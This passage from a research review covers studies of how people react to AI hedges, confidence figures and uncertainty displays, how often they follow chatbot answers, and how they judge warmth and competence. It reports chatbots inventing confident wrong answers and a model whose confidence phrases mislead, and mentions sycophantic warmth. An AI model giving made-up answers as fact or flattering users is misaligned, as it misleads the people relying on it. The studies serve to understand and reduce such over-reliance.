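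The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" at a confidence of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. In these judgments, the discrimination gap between readers and model was smaller by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o-mini and a third for PaLM 2 (last column of the table). Calibration improved for all three. With GPT-4o-mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence score, which was somewhat too low.

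These gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

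The hedged explanations also differed in content. The researchers had asked the models to explain why they were not sure, so the text often contained reasons for doubt. In one short example about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of the right answer and then gave a wrong option as correct. Readers may have responded to such content as well as to the hedge.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but it didn't change how often their own answers were right. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 45% of the time with PaLM 2, while the models were right on 52% and 47% of the same questions. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while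 the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The main reason is that most participants knew too little to find a better answer. Suppose a reader correctly believes that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options then average 20%. Unless the reader knows which of them is better, the best choice is still the model's answer, even though it is probably wrong. Recognising a doubtful answer helps only if the reader can act on the doubt, for example by looking up the answer, asking an expert or putting off the decision.

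### First-person and impersonal hedges

An earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), found that a hedge could improve decisions. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. Some of the search engine's answers came with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", and others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but…". The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

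Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. Accuracy seems to have improved because people relied less on the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted some of them. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but weaker and not statistically significant. Only a direct comparison could show that the two kinds of hedge differ in their effects.

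People may trust a chatbot less when it says "I'm not sure" than when it says "it's not clear." As with human advisors, they may take the first as self-doubt and the second as uncertainty about the question itself. Lower trust can protect users when the chatbot is often wrong.

When a question has two possible answers, hedging improves accuracy only if the extra answers it leads people to reject are more often wrong than right. That depends on how often the model is right and which answers it hedges. If nearly all of its answers are right, a first-person hedge on every one could make decisions worse, as in the invented example above.

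### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

A single hedge can't show which claim in a long, mostly reliable answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the answer or use a web search beside it.

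One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with separate uncertainty figures for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. A fourth saw the answer with the less certain words shaded in red. The answers were worded the same in every group.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Gave the right answer |
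|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

Shading individual words was meant to show doubt, but it raised agreement with the model. Agreement rose by about 6 points when the model was right and by 6 to 11 points when it was wrong, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates is used. The two increases were not detectably different, so people accepted more answers without becoming better at telling right ones from wrong ones. This may be because shading a few words made the rest of the answer look safe. Shading can also mislead because the model's uncertainty may be about which of two synonyms to use rather than about the fact.

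The step-by-step display left agreement almost unchanged but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it were also more likely to report relying on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display helped people judge an answer without looking elsewhere. The group's web searches offer some support for this, since they checked about a third of the AI's wrong answers but only about 15% of its right ones. However, they still gave no more right answers than people who were shown no uncertainty.

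None of the displays of the model's uncertainty reliably improved accuracy. The displays for whole answers and for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers, while confidence in the model's answers hardly differed between groups. Woo saw something similar with unsure human advisors.

The experiment can't show that level of detail alone caused these differences, because the bar, the diagram and the shading also look very different, and the researchers calculated the uncertainty for each with a different method. They argue that each level of detail needs a separate method in practice. They also kept cases in which the model was confident but wrong, because current methods often produce them. These cases limited how much any display could help.

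People shown no uncertainty information answered 66% of the medical questions correctly, although the model was right on only half of them. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants did no better than the model. Much of the difference is probably because the medical questions had only two possible answers and people could look things up. If people correct the model's errors by checking other sources, a display that makes checking seem unnecessary could leave more errors uncorrected.

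Some designers therefore try to help users act on uncertainty. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the passages in a long answer that most deserve attention, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, users checked answers more efficiently and directed their effort better with the tool than with confidence cues alone. The test was very small, but it supports the idea that people need help deciding what to do once they notice that an answer is uncertain.

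### Certainty shown as a label or percentage

An interface can also show certainty separately from the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a fact-checking task. For each of eight claims, 208 participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents the system had used, and then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment.

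One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high (about 5.9 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale). The explanations had no detectable effect on either measure, although people found them helpful.

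Some of the 16-point difference may come from the claims rather than the displayed certainty. The high and low percentages appeared with different claims, and there were only four claims at each level. The system may have given lower percentages where the evidence was weak, and participants could read that evidence themselves. They cited the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions and the system's certainty for 31%.

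Participants distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones fairly well, using 73.4% of the former and 35.7% of the latter. The certainty percentages can't have helped much, because the researchers had chosen claims so that certainty was high for as many wrong verdicts as right ones. The documents are a more likely reason, since nearly everyone opened at least one and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources, so having the evidence on the same screen seems to have made checking much more common.

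A larger experiment avoided the problem of comparing different claims by showing the same answer with high or low confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or a blood pressure drug. In most groups, the answer came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a percentage ("85%" or "30%"), a label, or a sentence about whether experts agreed.

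On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers that displayed high confidence at 3.77, and of those that displayed low confidence at 3.62. The difference was real but small, and it did not depend on whether the answer was right, so displayed confidence did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants did not have to make a decision, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have acted differently.

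This effect is much weaker than the one Steyvers and colleagues found for hedges. Their participants could compare 40 answers with different levels of certainty, while the participants here saw only one. A person who has never seen a chatbot report 30% confidence has little to compare it with. Regular users are probably somewhere in between, since they see many answers but few with an explicit confidence level.

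When participants learned whether an answer was right, their trust in the chatbot fell more on average if the answer had been given with high confidence. It fell most when a confident answer was wrong. The pattern is the same as with witnesses in court, where people also had to learn about the error before their trust fell.

### One phrase, two probabilities

Readers can misunderstand even an honest statement of uncertainty. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they interpreted a confidence percentage in different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

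In the fact-checking experiment, for example, the system answered "False" with 31% certainty to the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The researchers calculated that certainty from how evenly the model spread its probability over three options: true, false and not enough information. It can't be the probability the model gave to "False", because the most probable of three options always has at least a one-in-three chance. Few readers would guess how the figure was calculated, and they could reasonably conclude that the claim has a 69% chance of being true.

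*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was also 68% for the neutral "I would answer it's", so people treated an answer without a hedge much like one that began with "I'm fairly sure it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large for that.

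A model may also use a phrase such as "very likely" differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared what such phrases mean for models and for people. For people, they used the average probabilities that participants in earlier psychological studies gave to 115 phrases. For models, they told each one to use such phrases in its answers, recorded which answers were right, and found the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether an answer containing it was correct.

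| Phrase | People's average | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

People take "very likely" to mean about 85%, but the value fitted to GPT-4o is 36%. Suppose a student checks every answer that seems less than 80% certain. If a chatbot replies that an answer is "very likely" right, the student reads this as 85% and doesn't check it. If the student used the fitted value of 36% instead, they would check the answer.

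The order of the phrases is more informative than their fitted values. In these answers, "I think" was a better sign of accuracy than "very likely", while people assume the reverse. The values shouldn't be read literally, since the zero for "likely" would imply that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. They come from one set of science questions, with few examples of the rare phrases. They also show how a phrase relates to accuracy, which is different from how a model would define the phrase if asked.

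A mismatch like this can undo the benefit of hedging. Duan and colleagues scored how well the ordinary human meanings of the phrases separated right answers from wrong ones. The score was better than guessing in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so readers would usually benefit from taking the words at face value. But for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the score was 0.41, and someone who put more trust in its surer-sounding answers would have done worse than someone who ignored the wording. The score rose to about 0.6 when the phrases' ordinary meanings were replaced with values fitted to the model. On the science questions, values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others, but not equally well, so a user who learns how to interpret one chatbot's phrases can't fully rely on that knowledge with another.

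## How far people follow an AI answer simply because it is there

Researchers need to know how often people follow a chatbot's answer in its ordinary style before they can judge how much a confident or warm style adds. If 40% of people already follow a wrong answer, a more confident tone could raise that figure a lot. If 95% do, it could add at most five percentage points, although hedging could still lower the figure.

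### Questions people could decline to answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always leave the answer blank or write "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the model would make up an answer, which it nearly always did. The quality of the advice therefore can't explain why people followed it.

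In Study 1a participants queried the model live, and it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later studies used 18 recorded answers, three for each question, and showed participants one at random. In Studies 2 to 4 about half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined and the share they answered correctly.

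| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
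| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped answering "I don't know". In Study 2, unpaid participants with the AI answered 89% of the questions wrong, compared with 55% for those without it. Some of these wrong answers replaced "I don't know", but the share of right answers also fell, so people must have got some questions wrong that they would have got right without the AI.

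Unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7% and 11%, about what they would have scored by copying its answer every time. The AI's recorded answer for the turtle, "green", matches the answer key. Its recorded answer for a football kit, white with dark blue trim, might also have been marked correct, because the key accepts "white". Copying every answer would therefore have earned a score of about 6%, or 11% if the researchers accepted the kit answer.

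Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the AI, unpaid participants averaged 29.6, close to the 28% of questions they got right. With the AI, they averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. People gave a rating even when they declined to answer, which lowers the average for the group without AI but can't explain the gap. Even if every declined question had received a zero, the average for the rest would be only about 36.

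### Payment and unrequested advice

When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but they were wrong to believe the AI. They could have declined every question and lost nothing. Under the payment rule, their answers in Study 2 came to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with 7 cents for paid participants without the AI.

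Payment had no detectable effect on declining in Study 2, where participants saw the payment rule only once. In Studies 3 and 4 they saw it with every question, and people with the AI declined about 6 percentage points more often with payment than without it. In Study 3 they also consulted the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They gave more right answers in both studies, but still far fewer than people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three studies supported this. The sums were small, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

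In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without participants asking for it. The results were much the same as in Study 3, where unpaid participants asked for the AI's answer on 88% of questions. So the effect doesn't depend on a person choosing to consult the AI. That matters for search engines that show an AI summary above their results.

### What the film questions leave open

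These experiments didn't test hedged or cold versions of the answers. The recorded answers are fluent and state their claims as fact, often with invented detail. In one, a character's companion is a female capuchin monkey, but her pet in the film is a cat. The results therefore show the effect of an answer in a chatbot's usual style, and some of that effect may come from the style. In the earlier trivia task, people treated an unhedged answer much like one that began with "I'm fairly sure it's". The researchers also didn't attribute the same answers to a person or a website, so people might have followed an answer from any source.

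The researchers also selected these questions because the AI would get them wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues put them to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models got the car in one Italian comedy wrong but were often right about the other films. Participants who had used chatbots before had some reason to expect a good answer. Following the AI every time was sensible for anyone who expected it to do better than they would alone and couldn't spot its errors, so Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance by outcomes applies here. The experiments show that people failed to notice a run of invented answers, but not that they follow AI too much in general.

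### When the AI is right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, that varied whether the AI was right. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

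The table shows the share of questions people got right in two of the experiments. The AI columns include questions where people had access to the AI but didn't use it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI gave right answers | AI gave wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

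In Study 1, people consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The 79.8% overstates the AI's influence, because people tend to give the same wrong answers without it. Participants without the AI got 54% of the questions wrong.

Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. Access to an AI that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If this drop came entirely from the 53% of questions on which people consulted the AI, their accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. In that case, when people gave the same wrong answer as the AI, they would have been right without it about a third of the time and would probably have been wrong anyway the rest of the time.

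Access to the AI also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0% with the AI and 65.3% without it, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall detectably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They distinguish it from handing over a defined task, as people do with a calculator. The experiments don't fully support the term, because the researchers recorded whether people gave the AI's answer, not how they reached it. A person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same as one who copied the answer without thinking. There is some indirect evidence that people thought too little. In Study 1, people who scored higher on a short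 intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, and people who trusted AI more followed them more often. As with the film questions, the wrong answers always sounded confident, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of style either.

In Study 2, a limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy without the AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those under time pressure answered 71.3% of questions correctly when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. For someone in a hurry, the AI could more than make up for the accuracy lost to the time limit or reduce accuracy much further, depending on whether its answers were right.

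In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to reduce people's reliance on wrong AI answers by paying some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and telling them after each question whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the AI, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Payment alone had much less effect in the film experiments. Feedback may be the important difference, as it was with human advisors, but Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together and can't say which one helped.

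Even so, payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong AI answers. In the table, people who faced wrong answers scored 12 points below the no-AI figure without payment or feedback, and 19 points below it with both. Participants did better overall with payment and feedback because they solved more questions themselves, but those with a faulty AI lost much of that gain. The no-AI figures in Study 3 come from only one question per person, so the difference between the two gaps is uncertain.

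### Whether an earlier opinion makes people resist

People in these experiments relied much more on the AI's advice than decision-makers usually rely on an advisor's, but some experiments with AI have found more resistance. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in September 2026 that people discounted advice from an AI that disagreed with them.

One possible explanation is that people resist advice when they already have an opinion. In the usual judge-advisor experiment, participants commit to an estimate before they see any advice. The film questions were about details most people had never noticed, and participants could see the AI's answer before giving their own.

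An ideal judge would behave similarly, because Bednarik and Schultze's formula gives advice less weight when the judge is more accurate. People who know more should therefore resist advice more, even if they have no special attachment to their own views.

But having an opinion of one's own can't be the whole explanation, because some participants in the film experiments gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Almost everyone also thinks of an answer to Shaw and Nave's questions within seconds. The AI's correct answers contradicted that first impression, yet people who consulted the AI still followed them more than nine times in ten. Some of these people may have opened the chat before thinking about the question. Committing to an answer may protect people more than having one in mind. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and AI answers, and ask a random half to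 write down their own answer first.

The form of the answer may also matter. Someone estimating a distance can move part of the way towards the advice, but someone deciding whether the figure on a ship's bow is a boar or a crocodile has to either accept the advice completely or reject it. A high rate of following on such questions is therefore not directly comparable with the average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found people give to advice.

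Investment decisions allow for more gradual changes. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) examines whether algorithm aversion, a preference for human advisors over AI, makes people use AI advice less. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two experiments in which 716 people said which kind of advisor they preferred, then played 32 or 26 rounds of an investment game with real incentives and advice from an AI or a human. In related work at City St George's, University of London, Kappes and colleagues reported in November 2026 that people preferred human advice but that AI advice influenced them about as much.

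Other studies reach different conclusions about whether AI or human advisors have more influence. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisors with a financial incentive also steered people's choices, but significantly less. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest. By contrast, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that found a strong advantage for human advice when people had to decide whether to follow it.

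Some of the disagreement may come from how much the advisors argue for their advice. A chatbot that promotes a fund can give reasons and answer objections, while an advisor in a simpler experiment may supply only a number. In the chat logs from the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the AI advisors gave more facts than the human ones and justified their recommendations more often. Yet they did not change how much people donated. A donation has no correct answer for an advisor to reveal, and people may already have firm views about giving to charity, whereas few have firm views about two unfamiliar funds. This fits the idea that people resist advice where they already have an opinion, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

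### How often users question an answer

Experiment participants may follow an AI because they assume the researchers chose a good one. Records of ordinary conversations avoid this problem, although they seldom show whether an answer was right. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from two collections, one that users had shared publicly and one that users had agreed to release for research.

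An AI model sorted the messages. In about three quarters of cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users carried on without visibly questioning 71.3% of these answers. For the other 28.7%, they asked for a source or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

This figure doesn't measure how often people verify what a chatbot tells them. A user who checks the answer elsewhere and then continues the conversation counts as accepting it. The data also leave out every answer that got no reply, including those that users believed and acted on. People may be more likely to share conversations in which something went wrong, and the rate was higher in the shared collection (30.3%) than in the other one (25.2%). A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the model's labels for questioning but only 81% of its labels for accepting, so the model may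 have missed some doubts.

Much of the questioning occurs in a few conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the top tenth questioned about 71% of the answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. People who ask for technical help can often try the answer and see it fail, which gives them a reason to object.

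Biswas and Lin also examined whether the wording of an answer predicted the user's reaction. After answers that expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was 10% higher, and the ratio of users who disputed it to users who accepted it was 4% higher. Confident wording had no detectable link with asking for support and was associated with slightly more disputes. These associations are much weaker than the effects of hedges in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. They may also partly reflect the subject rather than the wording, since chatbots may hedge more on questions where users would have queried the answer anyway. A user who trusted a hedged answer less but didn't say so would not appear in these figures.

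## How people judge warmth and competence in an advisor

A confident tone suggests that an advisor knows the answer, and a friendly tone suggests that the advisor wants to help. People need an advisor who both knows the answer and wants to help, because a skilled financial advisor may be working for a commission and a loyal friend may know nothing about pensions.

### The stereotype content model

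The best-known account of these judgments is the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. When people meet a stranger, they want to know what the stranger intends and whether he or she can carry it out. Judgments of warmth, such as how friendly and sincere someone seems, concern those intentions, and judgments of competence concern the ability to act on them.

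People in nine samples rated groups in society on warmth and competence. Many groups scored high on one and low on the other. For example, people saw the elderly as warm but not very competent, and the rich as competent but cold. High-status groups seemed more competent, and groups that competed with others seemed colder. By the same logic, a salesperson who profits at the customer's expense should seem cold.

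A later review, *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), argues that people put warmth before competence. After seeing a face for a tenth of a second, people judge its trustworthiness more reliably than its competence. In an analysis of 200 words for personality traits, warmth had a weight of 0.58 in people's overall impressions and competence 0.42. The usual explanation is that a person's kindness or cruelty affects everyone nearby, while skill mainly benefits the person who has it. But an advisor's skill benefits the people they advise, so warmth may matter less in an advisor than in a first impression.

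### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, sort the same judgments into three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. It depends partly on how trusting a person is in general, and partly on how much of each quality they see in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a good accountant may be a poor judge of people. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

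Ability corresponds to competence, while warmth covers both benevolence and integrity. An advisor can have either of these last two without the other. A kind friend may praise a hopeless business plan to spare someone's feelings, while an auditor who doesn't care about the client may say honestly that the plan will fail. A gentle, encouraging tone is mainly a sign of benevolence, so a sycophantic chatbot can sound warm without being honest.

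An advisor needs knowledge as well as benevolence. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, a well-meaning mentor who doesn't know what to say to whom in a company could seriously harm an employee's career. They also expect benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, because people need time to learn whether someone cares about them. A chatbot can sound caring from its first message, before the user has any evidence of whether it cares.

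### Halo and compensation

Warmth could also change how competent an advisor seems, and psychologists have found effects in both directions. In a halo effect, a good impression on one dimension improves the impression on the other, so a warm advisor seems more competent. In a compensation effect, a warm advisor seems less competent.

The evidence for a halo effect between warmth and competence comes mostly from judgments of individuals, where Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report a modest positive correlation between the two. They also describe a 1946 study in which Solomon Asch gave students a list of someone's traits, including "intelligent" and "skillful", and added either "warm" or "cold". An intelligent person seemed wise if warm and sly if cold. Warmth can therefore change how people expect someone to use an ability.

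Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, found the opposite of a halo effect in four studies that varied either warmth or competence and measured the other. For example, participants read about the behaviour of a very competent group and a very incompetent one, without clear information about the warmth of either, and rated the competent group as colder. When the groups differed in warmth instead, participants rated the warmer one as less competent. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt summarise this trade-off in the title of a later paper, *You want to appear competent? Be mean! You want to appear sociable? Be lazy!* The trade-off seems particular to warmth and competence, because comparisons involving a third quality, such as health, produce a halo effect again.

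The difference may depend on whether people judge one party alone or compare two. People expect someone they judge alone to be consistently good or bad, but when they compare two parties, they tend to see one as warmer and the other as more competent. If this carries over to chatbots, people who use only one chatbot would think it more competent if it were friendly, while people comparing a friendly chatbot with a curt one would think the curt one knew more. Experiments that show each participant one tone could then give different results from experiments that show both.

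Either effect could make decisions worse. Suppose a judge and an advisor are equally accurate, each with errors that have a standard deviation of 40. By Bednarik and Schultze's formula, the best weight for the advice is 0.5, which reduces the standard deviation of the final error to 28.3. If a halo makes the advisor's errors seem half as large as they are, the judge gives the advice a weight of 0.8, and the standard deviation rises to 33.0. It rises by the same amount if compensation makes the errors seem twice as large, because the judge then gives the advice a weight of 0.2. But people usually give advice too little weight, so a small halo could improve their decisions.

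Evidence from AI systems doesn't settle whether the halo effect, where seeming competent makes an advisor seem warmer, is stronger than compensation, where it makes the advisor seem colder. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), making an AI manager's face look more or less competent changed its perceived warmth only when the face was male. *The silicon service spectrum* found that people saw moderately competent chatbots as the warmest and those at either extreme as colder, which fits neither effect alone.

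### Whether people judge AI systems this way

*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies with 3,300 people. In one, 99 participants wrote freely about systems such as Siri, Netflix recommendations and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. About 9% of what they wrote concerned warmth and 11% competence, more than most other subjects. In another study, participants rated the warmth of virtual assistants at an average of 3.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.66 for systems that play games against people.

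In the last study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with an AI for real money. Each player received 10 tokens per round and could give some away, and every token given was worth five to the other player. The researchers trained three versions of the AI to value the other player's rewards to different degrees. People rated the most generous version warmer than the most selfish one (3.08 versus 2.26 in the first round). Those who saw the AI as warmer gave it slightly more in the first round (an odds ratio of 1.16, where 1 means no link), but perceived competence made no detectable difference (1.02). In the second round, both were linked to giving more (1.39 for warmth and 1.13 for competence). Participants gave those later ratings after the game, so the AI's earlier generosity may have raised both the ratings and the gifts.

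Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, told 400 US residents that another player was either a human or an AI agent and had a skill rating of either 10 or 1 out of 10. To vary warmth, they described the player as either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself. Participants could send the player up to 10 tokens, which tripled in value, in the hope of getting some back. On average, they sent 6.32 tokens to AI partners and 3.47 to AI opponents. The gap was smaller for humans, at 6.31 and 4.85. Skill mattered much less, with 5.56 tokens sent to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones, although the researchers had expected competence to matter more than warmth for AI.

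Warmth in these games meant whose interests the AI served, not how it spoke. Intentions also matter more in these games than in most requests for advice, because a player who wants to keep the tokens can do so without any skill. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug interaction already assumes that it isn't trying to harm them, and needs to know whether its answer is correct.

People also consider intentions when they choose a system. In *The effects of warmth and competence perceptions on users' choice*, Gilad, Amir and Levontin (2021) varied warmth and competence across a series of studies. The studies had more than 1,600 participants, according to Technion's *Winning Warmth in AI Systems*. Warmth, which the paper defines as perceived intent, often took priority over competence. These findings concern which system people choose, and someone may choose a friendly system and still reject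 its answers.

### How a description changes expectations

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, kept a system's behaviour the same and changed only its description. In their main experiment, 140 participants planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot, but trained customer-support workers wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had seen. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" (competent and warm), and others on a "shrewd travel executive" (competent and cold), a "toddler" (warm but not competent) or an "inexperienced teenager" (neither). A fifth group got no description.

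| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Competent description | Incompetent description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 3.10 | 2.41 |
| Usability, after use | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 3.42 | 4.25 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 3.69 | 4.39 |

People who expected little of the system liked it more after using it. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by the gap between what they expected and what they got. The human workers were good at the task, so they easily exceeded low expectations. A chatbot that often failed might not benefit in the same way. Describing the system as incompetent also made people less interested in trying it. Among 80 other people who only read about the system, interest averaged 2.95 when it was described as competent and 1.50 when it was described as incompetent.

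Warm descriptions, by contrast, raised willingness to cooperate from 3.85 to 4.23 but had no detectable effect on willingness to keep using the system. Participants given a warm description also wrote more (101 words per conversation compared with 82) and talked for about four minutes longer. A warm description did not change how usable people expected the system to be, and a competent one did not change how warm they expected it to be, so there was no sign of a halo effect or compensation. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. It also measured attitudes and conversation length, not whether people followed the system's recommendations.

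### Replications with language models

In *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of this research with chatbot users in China. They asked 207 users for at least three words describing language models. The words mainly concerned warmth and competence, but the odds that a word concerned competence were almost three times the odds that it concerned warmth. Another 219 users rated how well 49 words fitted language models, and the same two dimensions emerged. Competence accounted for 36% of the variation in these ratings and warmth for 17%.

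People normally see patience as a warm trait, but in these users' ratings, "patient" clustered with the competence words. Wu and colleagues suggest people may treat a chatbot's patience as a feature of its design. Users still rated language models about as warm as most people they had met (5.11 versus 5.06 on a seven-point scale) and more competent (5.16 versus 4.81).

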